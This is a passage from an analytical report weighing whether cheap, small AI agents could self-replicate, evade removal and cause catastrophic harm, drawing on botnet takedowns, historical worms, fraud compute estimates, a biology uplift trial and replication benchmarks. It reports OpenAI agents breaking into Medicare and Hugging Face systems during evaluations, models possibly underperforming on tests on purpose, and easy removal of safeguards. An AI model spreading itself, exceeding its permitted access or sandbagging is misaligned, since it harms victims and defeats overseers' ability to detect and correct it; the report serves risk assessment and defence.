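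|---|---|
| Nobody removes any | 3.3 million |
| 10 days | 163,000 |
| 5 days | 8,100 |
| 2.9 days | About 100 |
| 2 days | About 1 |

The calculation assumes that each copy reproduces at a steady rate for as long as it survives, that there are always more vulnerable machines, and that a machine stays clean once someone has removed the agent. A shortage of vulnerable machines would slow the growth. Reinfection would speed it up, because defenders would have to clean the same machine again.

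A few neglected machines can greatly raise the average time a copy survives. If nine copies in ten last one day and the tenth lasts 30 days, the average is 3.9 days, so the population can grow even though defenders remove most copies quickly.

The best available evidence on removing malware from home devices comes from Mirai, the 2016 botnet of routers and cameras. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that internet providers cleared 92 percent of infections within 14 days when they quarantined infected customers. A quarantined customer can reach only approved sites and sees instructions for cleaning the device. Among customers who received no notification, 74 percent of infections disappeared in the same period.

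If infections ended at a constant rate, these figures imply an average survival of about 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification. Both are longer than 2.9 days. Quarantine at that speed would shrink a population that doubled more slowly than about every 3.8 days, while removal without notification would shrink it only if the doubling time were above 7.2 days. Mirai was also unusually easy to remove because it was stored in a device's working memory, which a restart cleared. The 14 days also exclude the time the provider took to discover the infection.

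Nobody knows how fast a real agent's population would double. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* says that infections would probably double over days rather than minutes. In the previous section's estimates, the population took 44 days to double if the agent worked out the setup for every TV box separately, and about three days if it reused its first solution. With a doubling time of 44 days, the population shrinks if copies last less than 64 days on average, so restarts and replacements might be enough to shrink it. With a doubling time of three days, copies would have to last less than about 4.3 days on average, and even the Mirai quarantine was slower than that.

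Splitting a model across many weak devices makes it fragile. If a device stays infected for 10.4 days on average, and a copy stops working when it loses any of its 15 devices, the average copy lasts about 17 hours. A design that could replace lost devices would last longer, but the cheapest hardware still seems poorly suited to an agent that has to run for months. A 9-billion-parameter model on a single gaming computer doesn't have this weakness.

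Identifying the cause differs from the other stages because defenders may have to do it only once. When they know what the agent looks like, software can often detect the other copies, unless the agent changes its own code a great deal. But while investigators are still looking for the cause, an agent that doubles in number every two days grows 32-fold every ten days.

### Botnets that outlasted their discovery

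Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Security companies studied it closely, and in February 2009 they announced a coalition to block the web addresses its creators could use to send it instructions. The effort largely succeeded, and the creators eventually abandoned the worm. But *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken over those addresses, and that national cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference.

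Kimwolf, which consists mostly of cheap TV boxes, was far more conspicuous. Its operators used it to flood websites with traffic. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) reports that Kimwolf and Aisuru, an older botnet apparently run by the same people, produced a record-breaking 35-second attack in November 2025. According to court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands in all and Kimwolf more than 25,000.

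Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the Kimwolf botnet had more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. The security company Synthient was counting more than two million by January 2, 2026, when KrebsOnSecurity published *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network*.

KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) traces the history of one internet address, which shows the delays most clearly. Someone in an online chat group shared the address on November 24, 2025, when it was already directing Kimwolf traffic. The Chinese security company XLab saw it distributing both botnets on December 8. The people who noticed the address couldn't shut it down themselves. The hosting company that owned it could, and says it received a notification on December 10 and dealt with the customer immediately.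 Even if it did, 16 days had passed since the address appeared in the chat group, enough time for eight doublings at the rate in the example above.

XLab published its findings on December 17. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice announced that it had disrupted the servers that controlled Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, with help from Canada, Germany and at least 15 companies. By then, Aisuru had been active for at least 19 months and Kimwolf had been publicly known for about three. The authorities had announced no arrests. Seizing the servers stops the operators from sending orders through them, but it doesn't remove the malware from infected devices.

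The XCPE case shows why infected devices are hard to clean. In the autumn of 2026, Google and its partners took the botnet's servers offline, and Google estimates that this also cut attackers off from at least ten million other devices. But as Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains, the malicious software on the TV boxes reinstalls itself after a restart, so deleting it doesn't get rid of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners can't patch many such devices, including home routers, and have to replace them. Google warns that one-off takedowns won't solve the problem, because the people behind these networks quickly move to new software.

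In all three cases, defenders made most of their progress by attacking central control. Anthropic's researchers warn that a replicator would have no central point to shut off. Without instructions, a Conficker infection mostly sat idle, whereas an AI agent with its own model and a standing goal could carry on. The botnet record is therefore less reassuring. But people ran these botnets, and XCPE's operators kept changing its settings to avoid detection. An agent working alone would have to do all such maintenance itself.

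The skeptical argument is stronger when an agent depends on a large model that someone else runs, because that model is a central point, as GLM-5.2's server was in Anthropic's test.

### Two break-ins by frontier agents

Two incidents from 2026 show how long the stages can take even when the agents belong to a company that keeps detailed records. Both involved frontier agents from OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about what a small model could do.

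On June 18, agents running on an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in, by writing to a publicly listed email address. OpenAI said no personal health records were involved.

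Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Evidently, nobody had acted on any trace of it in the portal's own records.

In the other incident, the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, the victim did notice. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face made it public on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI found on July 20 that they were probably its own. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack within five days of its start, and identifying the probable source took about four more.

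The review that followed uncovered the Australian breaches. OpenAI was soon searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. OpenAI could trace these incidents because it had kept records of what its agents did. A criminal who runs a small open-weight model on a private computer has no reason to keep such records or notify victims.

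### When the agent needs very little

The argument from detection works best against agents that need a lot of resources. A group running a 744-billion-parameter model needs several datacenter processors, a way to pay for them and a company willing to rent them out. An agent that runs a 9-billion-parameter model on its user's own laptop needs none of these. If its plan requires no further resources, the fourth premise is false, and there is no resource acquisition to detect. Even a desktop computer with a 450-watt graphics card running day and night uses only about 11 extra kilowatt-hours a day, which gives the power company no reason to investigate. The argument is therefore weakest against the agents that are cheapest to run, which are the ones the original worry was about.

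A skeptic can reply that large-scale harm needs large-scale access, however little computing the agent uses. An agent that disrupts ten thousand companies has to break into each one, leaving some trace every time. This is true, but each company sees only its own part. One unfamiliar login looks like an employee on holiday until someone compares it with records from other companies. Whether that happens in time depends on how soon the damage follows the break-in. If the agent does its damage within days, a delay like the three months between the first public report on Kimwolf and the seizure of its servers would be too long.

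Defenders have a better chance against a civilisation-scale plan. Killing ten million people would probably take months of preparation, and perhaps purchases, physical materials and the cooperation of people who could report it. That would give defenders more time for all four stages, and more people might notice. But the extra time helps only if somebody is looking, and XCPE ran for years on more than a million devices in people's homes.

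## How much damage simple programs have done

Some very simple programs have done enormous damage, so large harm does not require a lot of computation. The four computer worms and one trading program described here are among the worst cases, not typical ones, but the worst cases are what matter for catastrophe. None of the five was an AI agent, and each followed steps that people had written in advance.

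### Four worms and a trading program

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet, which connected about 60,000 computers. The US Congress's auditing office reports that the first alarms came at nine in the evening and that the worm was on thousands of machines by early morning (GAO 1989). It destroyed nothing, but it copied itself so often that machines slowed down or stopped. Press accounts said it had reached 6,000 computers, apparently by extrapolating from one university. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer, and put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but cut them off from repair advice. Programmers at Berkeley published patches about a day after the first alarms, and most sites were rid of the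 worm a day later.

The Slammer worm, which appeared in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. A quantized 9-billion-parameter model is roughly 12 million times as large. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected about 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the early minutes. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks. As a result, airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

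The two destructive worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, both used an attack that the US National Security Agency is widely believed to have developed and then lost control of. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, as Guan and colleagues recount, and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, largely halted it by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. NotPetya followed in June, starting from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company. CS Hub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* reports 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and victims in 64 other countries. The White House blamed Russia for the attack and described it as "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", according to Fortune (2018). The usual estimate of the damage is over $10 billion.

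On August 1, 2012, newly installed code in the trading program of Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, set off an old, defective function. The function could not detect when a customer's order was complete, so the program kept sending orders. The SEC (2013), which regulates American securities markets, found that the firm sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. When the program stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, according to Courthouse News. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the firm eventually lost more than $460 million, which brought it close to bankruptcy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

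| Program | Reach | Main damage done in | Cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | Two days | $100,000 to $10 million | Disconnection and patches |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 machines | Hours | No reliable figure | Few vulnerable machines left; filters then blocked its traffic |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of systems | Days | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | A built-in off switch, then patches |
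| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in about 65 countries | Days, with weeks of recovery | Over $10 billion | Few reachable machines left; firms shut down and rebuilt |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One firm's trading | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Staff stopped the orders |

Knight's program needed no skill to do this much harm, because the firm had already connected it to the market and given it permission to trade. It faced no defender, had no difficult step to complete and didn't have to acquire anything. The thermostat wired to a dam in the earlier example is dangerous for the same reason.

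### What the skeptic and the critic can each take from this

A skeptic can point out that worms have been spreading since 1988 without causing a civilisation-scale disaster. That is reassuring, but 38 years is a short record for judging rare events. If the chance of such a disaster had been 8 percent a year, there would have been only about a 4 percent chance of seeing none in that time, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. If the chance had been 2 percent a year, there would have been about a 46 percent chance of seeing none, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size, which would still be alarming.

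The skeptic can also say that people or the worms' own faults contained every outbreak. This is true of the Morris worm and WannaCry, but less true of Slammer, which stopped growing mainly because it ran out of machines to infect. Slammer attacked a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. Mistakes in Slammer's code for picking targets meant that each copy tried only some of the internet's addresses, but the copies started from different points, so together they covered the addresses that any one copy missed.

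The worms did less damage than they could have, partly because of choices their authors made. GAO's experts thought a slightly enhanced version of the Morris worm could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer would have been far more severe with a malicious payload or a more widespread flaw to exploit. So neither worm shows how much damage a program of its size could do if its author tried to cause as much as possible.

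The critic's main reply is that Morris's worm had four fixed methods and Slammer had one, while an agent could choose an attack for each machine. Suppose 50 common weaknesses are each present on 2 percent of machines, independently of one another. A worm that exploits one of them can reach 2 percent of machines, while an agent that can exploit all 50 can reach 64 percent.

Reasoning takes time, however. Slammer could infect a machine with a single message and didn't wait for a reply, while the Toronto worm took days to spread through a small network. Nobody has shown an agent with both Slammer's speed and the Toronto worm's flexibility. The critic is right that the limit on past worms may not apply to agents, but the time agents spend reasoning gives defenders longer to respond.

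### NotPetya and the legal threshold

NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion, ten times the legal threshold of $1 billion. Much of that was lost business, but even if the statutes don't count it, the remaining losses need to be only a tenth of the total to reach the threshold. The attack is naturally a single incident because it was one program released in one campaign. Six large companies alone reported losses of roughly $2.3 billion, so the total exceeds the threshold even if the $10 billion estimate is too high.

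The total may leave out some of the harm. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that disruption spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold.

The strong skeptical claim, that programs running on very little computation cannot cause a catastrophe even in principle, is therefore false if catastrophe is defined by the legal threshold. NotPetya does not refute the claim about low-compute agents built on current models, because its makers planned the attack and chose the way in before the program ran. The record shows that the finished program can be tiny, but not whether a small model could do the work its makers did. The weak claim, that frontier systems are the larger risk, is not affected.

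None of the five cases comes near the civilisation-scale threshold. Ten trillion dollars is about a thousand times the damage NotPetya caused. None of the programs is known to have killed as many as fifty people.

### Fraud and disinformation on consumer hardware

Worms are only one way for simple software to do harm. Puri studied whether low-compute models, as defined in the first section, could run campaigns of fraud, extortion and disinformation.

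He took more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For a given score and date, he took all the models that had beaten the score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below, so that one unusually good small model couldn't set the trend. The size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell tenfold in a year, and the sizes needed for other scores from 30 to 50 percent also fell considerably. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 percent. In Meta's Llama family, the scores of small and large models both moved towards about 45 percent.

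Puri then chose a historical case for each type of campaign and estimated how much computing an AI model would need to reproduce it.

| Campaign | Historical case | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent company email | Ubiquiti Networks, 2015, over $46 million lost | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Disinformation | Automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
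| Sexual extortion | The DeepNude app, 2019 | About 100,000 fake images in one to three months |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Scams reported by American adults in 2023 | A live conversation with replies within seconds |

He measured the computing needed to produce each piece of text, image or speech on a V100, an older datacenter chip from Nvidia. The speed a campaign requires is then

speed needed = computing for all the pieces / time available

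Puri repeated the calculation many times with different message lengths, image sizes and models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. He then widened the range by a factor of ten in each direction, to allow for work he had left out and for more efficient software. One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop could handle most of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, had more capacity than the highest estimates required.

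A rough calculation supports this. The Brexit accounts took two weeks to post 65,000 messages. At 100 tokens each, those messages come to 6.5 million tokens, which one consumer graphics card can produce in a few hours.

The simulation measures how much computing the campaigns need, not whether they would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry them out well enough, though he expects that they soon will be able to if they can't already. His evidence on performance covers only parts of a campaign. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In others, people identified fake faces and voices only about 60 percent of the time. The email simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls accounts inside the company, which may be the hardest part.

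So a shortage of computing power probably won't prevent these crimes, but they are well below the thresholds for catastrophe. Ubiquiti's loss was about a twentieth of the legal threshold. Posts that take the same amount of computing power to produce can have very different effects, from none at all to a riot. Puri argues that a campaign's scale is a poor guide to its effect and says the Brexit posts are thought to have influenced a major political event, but his simulation doesn't test whether they did.

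### When small harms add up

Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion in losses from fraudulent company email in 2023. That is nearly three times the legal threshold in dollars, but it is the total for a year of separate frauds against different victims. Fraud also mostly transfers money instead of destroying anything. The victims are harmed, but the economy keeps its factories, hospitals and workers.

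Even destructive attacks don't simply accumulate, because people repair the damage. In a steady state,

companies out of action at once = companies disabled per day × days each takes to recover

If attacks disable 1,000 companies a day and each recovers in five days, about 5,000 are down at any time. The attacks hit 365,000 companies over a year, but customers can go elsewhere and repair firms can keep up. If recovery takes 100 days instead, 100,000 companies are down at once. If all 365,000 fail on the same morning, the firms that would normally help with repairs may be disabled too.

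Small harms are therefore most dangerous when they happen together, recovery is slow, or they hit something that everyone depends on. The NotPetya study gives some evidence for this. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected customers lost more if they had fewer alternative suppliers, and that companies got through the shock by using cash reserves and borrowing from banks. Alternative suppliers and bank loans would help less if those suppliers and banks were also under attack.

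Banks are the most worrying example of a shared dependency. MBA NewsLink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk* describes a model of the American wholesale payments network in which an attack that impaired any one of the five most active banks affected 38 percent of the network on average. This result is modeled, not observed, and large banks are among the best-defended targets an agent could choose.

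Recovery can also depend on luck. After NotPetya, Maersk, one of the world's largest shipping companies, restored its systems from a single backup in Ghana that had survived because a power cut had taken it offline, according to the trade site SmarterMSP, which was retelling an account by the journalist Andy Greenberg.

### What a larger catastrophe would add

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year. An attack would have to stop all of this production for about a month, or a tenth of it for most of a year, to cause $10 trillion in losses through disruption alone. Past attacks have caused much shorter disruptions. Liberty Street Economics, a blog by economists at the New York Fed, mentions the ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline company, and JBS, a beef processor. Both companies halted operations for several days, and the shortages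 lasted longer. These cases show that an attack on computers can stop physical work, but that people usually restart it.

To keep a tenth of the economy shut, an agent would have to prevent this recovery, either by breaking back in repeatedly or by damaging equipment that takes months to replace. If it tried to break back in, it would face adaptive defenders at their most alert, already searching for it. Physical damage requires control of industrial equipment and a way past its safety systems, and some botnets have access to a million household devices without having either of these.

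Killing ten million people is harder still, because losing a computer rarely kills anyone. The deaths would have to come from a long failure of water, power, food or medicine across many regions, or from a weapon. Making a weapon takes work that software can't do by itself, such as obtaining and handling materials and testing the product. Puri suggests that someone might use very little computing to design a deadly pathogen, but notes that they would still need a laboratory to make it.

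### A trial of novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence about one such physical step. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

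The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but most still failed. This fits the earlier argument that repeated attempts help much less when each one takes days.

The AI models may still have helped people in the trial. People with the models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them got through than people without the models. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight disadvantage but probably rules out a threefold gain.

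The trial was too small to show much more. Its designers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, makes the same criticism and concludes that AI may provide some help.

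Some conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the steps into one process. The models also ran without their usual safety filters. Other conditions may have understated what AI can do. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

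Participants used the frontier models of mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what frontier models can do in late 2026. The models' age matters less for low-compute agents. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is right, the best small models of 2026 may offer about as much help as the models in the trial. The result could therefore be a reasonable first guess about current low-compute models, although nobody has tested them this way. It applies to people who got advice from a model. An agent without a person or a robot to do the work would have no chance at any of the five tasks.

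Other studies also find a gap between knowledge and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an experiment in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that the measured help from AI across a whole biological attack remains low and doesn't rise steadily with newer models. It also warns that models may recognise a test and perform worse on purpose.

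Newer laboratory evidence is scarce. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, described a small trial in which novices wrote plans that no one tested in a laboratory. At the time, Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

The physical barrier also depends on who is using the agent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that people working alone are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment and make better use of a model's output. Five novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core laboratory tasks without AI. A group that already has a laboratory and trained staff has overcome much of this barrier before it uses a model of any size.

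## Which observations would overturn the skeptical view

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one view of cheap heuristic agents. One way to test the skeptical view is to turn each of its arguments into a prediction that can fail. The prediction needs a date, because low-compute models improve every year, and it must state the model's maximum size and how much help it may get. Otherwise, after a small model passes a test, a skeptic can always reply that the real obstacle was something else.

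The predictions in the table cover low-compute models released by the end of 2027. They mainly test the middle version of the skeptical claim, that cheap agents built on current kinds of models cannot cause a catastrophe. NotPetya already refuted the strong version under the legal threshold for catastrophe. A single event can hardly refute the weak version, which is only that cheap agents pose less risk than frontier systems.

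| Argument | What the skeptic predicts | What would refute it | Nearest result so far | What that result lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors compound | Small models almost never finish a task that takes a skilled person a week | One finishes such tasks in a fifth of runs, against live opponents and without help | The Toronto worm ran unaided for seven days and took 70% of its network | Opponents, a single long task, and a model known to be under 30 billion parameters |
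| Defenders adapt | Good defenders stop cheap agents | An agent keeps spreading for weeks on several monitored networks where vulnerable machines are rare | Claude Opus 4.6 captured 6 of 13 flags on a defended company range | A small attacker and repeated runs |
| Hard steps need frontier models | No small model can spread through unfamiliar devices alone | A model copies itself through ten generations on shop-bought devices that also run it | GLM-5.2 spread a weaker model to all eight emulated devices in 4 of 5 trials | A model that fits the devices, and real devices |
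| Gathering resources is easy to notice | Defenders find and remove a replicator before it does serious harm | A replicator in the wild is still growing 90 days after a coordinated removal effort begins | Conficker remained on nearly a million machines for six years | An AI agent, and continued growth |
| Scale of damage | No cheap agent causes harm above the legal threshold | Investigators trace one incident above that threshold to such an agent | NotPetya cost over $10 billion | An AI agent, since people planned the attack |

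The fifth of runs, ten generations and 90 days are judgement calls. Other figures would do, provided both sides accept them before the test.

Refuting one argument would not overturn the skeptical view, because a single remaining obstacle could be enough to prevent catastrophe. For example, a model that copied itself through ten generations of TV boxes might still fail to get past a hospital's security team. A replicator that kept growing on monitored networks during a removal effort would be much stronger evidence against the view, since it would count against several arguments at once. Harm above the threshold would refute the conclusion directly, regardless of which argument had been wrong.

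### How strict the tests have to be

A working week is about 40 hours. On the two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, a model with a one-hour time horizon would finish a 40-hour task between 0.2 and 4 percent of the time, even with nobody opposing it. At 4 percent, the chance of at least one success in 50 runs is 87 percent, so one success would not be surprising. Ten successes would mean that the model's horizon was far longer than an hour, or that success declines with task length much more slowly than either curve implies. The task's length also has to be measured by how long a person would need to do it. The Toronto worm was active for a week, but it spent that time on dozens of separate break-ins, each of which would probably take an expert much less than a week.

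Researchers can test whether a replicating model runs on the hardware it spreads to by switching off every machine they started with and seeing whether the copies keep running. GLM-5.2 would have failed this test because it ran on a separate server.

Even a network that passed might not strictly be a replicator. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech researcher, told Engadget that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer for a model split across several devices. He expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, a small program that gets onto a device, installs other code and takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Such a botnet could do just as much damage, but defenders could attack the machines that issue the instructions.

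Survival alone is a poor test because ordinary malware survives too. Marcus Hutchins, who halted WannaCry, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that he later worked on several major takedowns of self-propagating botnets. He argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are not especially new and don't require AI. His experience suggests that defenders can often disrupt self-spreading software, though thousands of idle copies may remain for years, as with Conficker. To overturn the skeptical view, a replicator would therefore have to keep growing or acting without people repairing it.

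The prediction about damage may be the hardest to judge. Jeff Watkins, one of the experts Live Science interviewed, thinks the more immediate worry is criminals who use AI agents to speed up crimes they already commit. If a gang used a small model for half its break-ins, did the rest by hand and caused a billion dollars of damage, both sides could cite the case as evidence. It would help to know whether the gang could have done the same damage without the agent, but investigators would need the agent's records to find out, and criminals have little reason to keep them.

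None of this would settle the claim about civilisation-scale harm. Waiting for ten million deaths would be unreasonable, so we would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as an agent that repeatedly broke back into a power company while engineers were restoring service, or a laboratory trial in which small models clearly helped novices finish the physical work.

### Successes that look decisive

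An agent's record against a network full of vulnerable machines can be very misleading about how it would do where few are vulnerable. The Toronto worm succeeded in about 34 percent of its attempts. If only 2 percent of machines had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent as much effort on each protected machine as on each vulnerable one, it would have needed about 147 attempts for each machine it took. At its average of 66 attempts a week, that would have taken more than two weeks.

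Rare targets also make detection more likely. If each failed attempt has a 1 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detection before the first success rises from about 2 percent on the Toronto network to about 59 percent on the mostly protected one. An agent that quickly recognised protected machines and skipped them would do better. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not measure the ability to find scattered targets.

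This objection has less force for some household devices. Anthropic's emulated devices were very easy targets, but according to Centrum.cz, some of the TV boxes that the Kimwolf botnet exploited had a similar open maintenance port when they left the factory.

The Toronto worm copied itself with the researchers' installation tools, so its success is evidence of what a model can do with a skilled team's help. The result is still relevant to misuse, because criminals can write tools or obtain them from others. It would be more impressive if the same model and tools worked on kinds of machines that the toolmakers had never seen.

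Open-weight models can also require a lot of compute. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a laptop, so its success shows little about models that would fit on one. A fair test of low-compute models has to count every model the agent consults while it works.

Benchmark scores can hide how easy a task was. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for replication and persistence, counts both copying a local file and copying to another machine as self-replication, though its designers consider copying to another machine much more complex and more relevant to risk. Eight frontier models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, but that total does not show how many successes involved only local copying. In Fudan University's first experiment, one model succeeded 50 percent of the time and another 90 percent, but the models only had to start a running copy on a separate filesystem, as *Have frontier AI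 systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* explains.

Refusals can also change a score. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* excludes runs in which a model refused the task. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, since refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp worked on this question with the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google" for removing a model's safeguards works. But a percentage that excludes refusals overstates how often the model would do the task as released.

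### When a failed test means little

Failures need the same scrutiny, because a capable model can fail in a poor harness. Guan and colleagues argue that researchers can judge a model's abilities only together with its harness. They cite Incalmo, an attack system that succeeded on 37 of 40 test networks after its designers reorganised it around the usual stages of an attack. Incalmo used large commercial models, but another study they cite raised the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model by more than 40 percent with eight hours on one datacenter processor. At the rental price used earlier, that improvement cost about $16, which an attacker could easily afford. A tester who skips this step may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

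Testers can also give up too soon. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the smallest local models got ten conversations each to write a working replicator, while most of the larger ones, including a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, got one. A model that succeeds in a fifth of its conversations has an 80 percent chance of failing a single conversation but only an 11 percent chance of failing ten in a row. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the local models most likely to succeed. Palisade's 25 failed runs with a 35-billion-parameter model are more informative, though they are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent.

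A test should also include a model that can pass it, because if every model fails, the harness may be broken. Larger models passed both this test and Anthropic's, so the tasks were possible and the small models' failures are real evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the right change in confidence after a failed test. Suppose an incapable agent always fails, and a capable agent fails with probability m, the test's miss rate. If a person's confidence in the skeptical view was c before the test, then afterwards it should be

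c / (c + (1 − c) × m)

Someone who starts at 60 percent and sees a failure in a test that misses a capable agent half the time should move to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75 percent

If the test misses a capable agent only one time in ten, the same failure should raise their confidence to about 94 percent. A second failure on the weaker test would raise it from 75 to about 86 percent, provided the two tests can go wrong for different reasons. If both use the same faulty harness, the second failure should barely change their confidence.

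The lack of known incidents is also weak evidence if few people are looking. Suppose small agents caused ten serious incidents in a year, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being traced to an agent and reported. There would be a 35 percent chance that the public heard of none. Identification could well be that rare, because an agent's break-in may look like any other. In the Australian Medicare case, even a frontier agent's intrusion became known only because OpenAI reported it.

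A monitoring product that catches the Toronto worm would not prove much either, because the worm did nothing to hide itself. Guan and colleagues warn that a future attacker could use the same reasoning ability to work out how to hide.

### Who tests small models

By November 2026, several groups had tested small models for dangerous abilities, mostly in separate projects with different tasks. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had tested open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters, and Palisade had included three smaller models in a campaign of more than 1,000 experiments. Nobody appears to run a regular public test that gives the best low-compute models a good harness and pits them against live defenders. Guan and colleagues complain that most evaluations of AI's ability to attack computers have covered closed models, leaving the threat from open-weight ones "largely unexamined".

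Public institutes mostly study frontier models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calls early detection of replication abilities essential because autonomous replication may be especially difficult to reverse. But its results come from unnamed frontier models, and AISI does not seem to have published newer replication results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tracks frontier risks, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026). Guan and colleagues note that an earlier edition rated all 17 models it tested as low-risk for cyberattacks because none had completed a full attack against state-of-the-art defences. That rating provides little reassurance about targets without such defences.

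Company safety frameworks mainly cover the companies' own most capable models, and they generally don't require anyone to test a 9-billion-parameter model that another developer has released. Replication has also become less prominent in these frameworks. The blog Live in the Future claims that Anthropic removed self-replication from its highest safety thresholds, and OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic, in the same year that success in Palisade's tests rose from 6 to 81 percent.

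The claim is partly right. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists autonomous replication as a research category, so no threshold triggers safeguards for it, though OpenAI still treats it as a possible source of severe harm. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for further testing, so at least part of the change came before 2025.

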